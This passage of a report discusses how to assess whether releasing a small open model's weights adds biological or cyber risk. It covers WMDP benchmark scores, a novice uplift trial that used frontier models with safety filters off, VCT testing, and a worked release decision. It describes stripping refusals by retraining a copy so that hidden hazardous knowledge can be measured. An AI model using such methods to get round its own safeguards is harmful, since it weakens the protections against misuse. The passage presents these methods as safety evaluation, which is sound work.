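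The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached the intermediate steps. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models managed to grow cells, compared with 63% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). The combined estimate in the last row also suggests that the models helped, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

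Models that beat experts on written tests helped novices little, partly because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models also often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

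Participants in the trial used the best models then available, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The trial didn't test any small models. If the larger models made no clear difference, a model with 4 billion parameters and much less knowledge would probably have helped even less. This reasoning applies only to novices working under similar conditions, not to experts, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, or to models released since.

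Smaller trials are even harder to interpret. Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

### WMDP as a screening test

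The best argument for WMDP is that it is quick to run. At the speeds reported earlier for Llama 2 7B, both parts take about five minutes, compared with eight weeks for the laboratory trial. WMDP also works on base models, and published scores exist for dozens of small models, so results can be compared. A developer can run it on every version of a model and on copies that it has retrained to see what an attacker could recover.

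A WMDP score can overstate or understate a model's usable knowledge. A high score may come partly from shortcuts or leaked questions, and even real knowledge of the facts may have no practical use. A low score may come from refusals or from editing that further training would undo. It is also weak evidence of what a model can do with a document in front of it, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that this matters less when the user could have found and read the document without the model.

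The test still has some use despite these problems, but they limit what a fixed cutoff can do. The models of 3 to 4 billion parameters listed so far score between 59% and 68% on WMDP-Bio, so a cutoff of 50% would stop all of them and a cutoff of 75% would stop none. Comparing a new model's score with those of similar models that people can already download is more informative.

Reflection applied this idea to Beam by asking whether the model would add materially to the risk from comparable open models. It concluded from the knowledge tests, practical tasks, refusal tests and human trial together that Beam would not. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a long series of releases could raise the risk a great deal without any one of them failing this comparison. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed standard, such as the experts' score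 on VCT.

### A release decision for a 4-billion-parameter model

A developer who wants to publish the weights of a 4-billion-parameter instruct model can use the table to see which results would call for more work.

| Result | Possible reasons | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and both WMDP scores unexpectedly low | Faulty set-up or a weak model | Repeat the run with a model whose scores are known |
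| Normal MMLU, biology more than 10 points below expectation | Refusals, filtering or unlearning | Count refusals, retrain a copy on relevant text and test again |
| Almost the same score with the questions deleted | Shortcuts or leaked questions | Robust and cloze sets, reworded questions |
| Biology clearly above similar models | Specialist training data | VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
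| Cybersecurity clearly above similar models | Better knowledge or better code reading | Practical tasks in an isolated system |
| VCT close to the experts' score | Practical laboratory knowledge | Biology tasks with tools, then perhaps a trial with people |

In this invented case, the model gets 65% on MMLU, 65% on WMDP-Bio and 53% on WMDP-Cyber. The rough conversion from MMLU given earlier predicts about 69% on WMDP-Bio and 45% on WMDP-Cyber. The biology score is within the usual scatter around its prediction, while the cybersecurity score is 8 points above its prediction.

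The model scores 55% on the robust set of WMDP-Bio and 39% on the cloze set, against 54% and 38% for the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B. The differences are well within the margin of error, so the new model seems to contain no more hazardous biology knowledge than one already available. Because WMDP-Bio measures little practical knowledge, the developer still runs the 107 text questions of the revised VCT, using a copy trained not to refuse. The copy gets nine right, or 8%, with a margin of about 5 points. This is clearly below the experts' 21.1%, so there is no reason to pay for a human trial.

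If the model had answered 22 questions correctly, or 21%, the margin of error would have been nearly 8 points, and the developer couldn't have distinguished its score from an expert's. The developer would then need to run the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, test the model on biology tasks with tools, and compare it with larger open models. A trial with people would make sense only if the model outperformed the larger models, and the trial would need far more than 20 participants.

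After a new model scores high on WMDP-Cyber, its developer rewords a sample of the questions and shuffles the options to check for leaked answers. The score holds up, so the developer gives the new model and a similar public model the same 100 practice cybersecurity challenges in an isolated system, with the same tools and number of attempts. The new model solves 14 and the public one 12. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the new model shows no measurable practical advantage over the public one, and the developer publishes the weights.

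If the new model had solved 30 challenges and the older one 12, the difference would have been 18 points, plus or minus 11. In that case, the developer should withhold the weights, even though the biology results were unremarkable, and have outside security specialists test the model with better tools. Meanwhile, it could offer the model through its own server.
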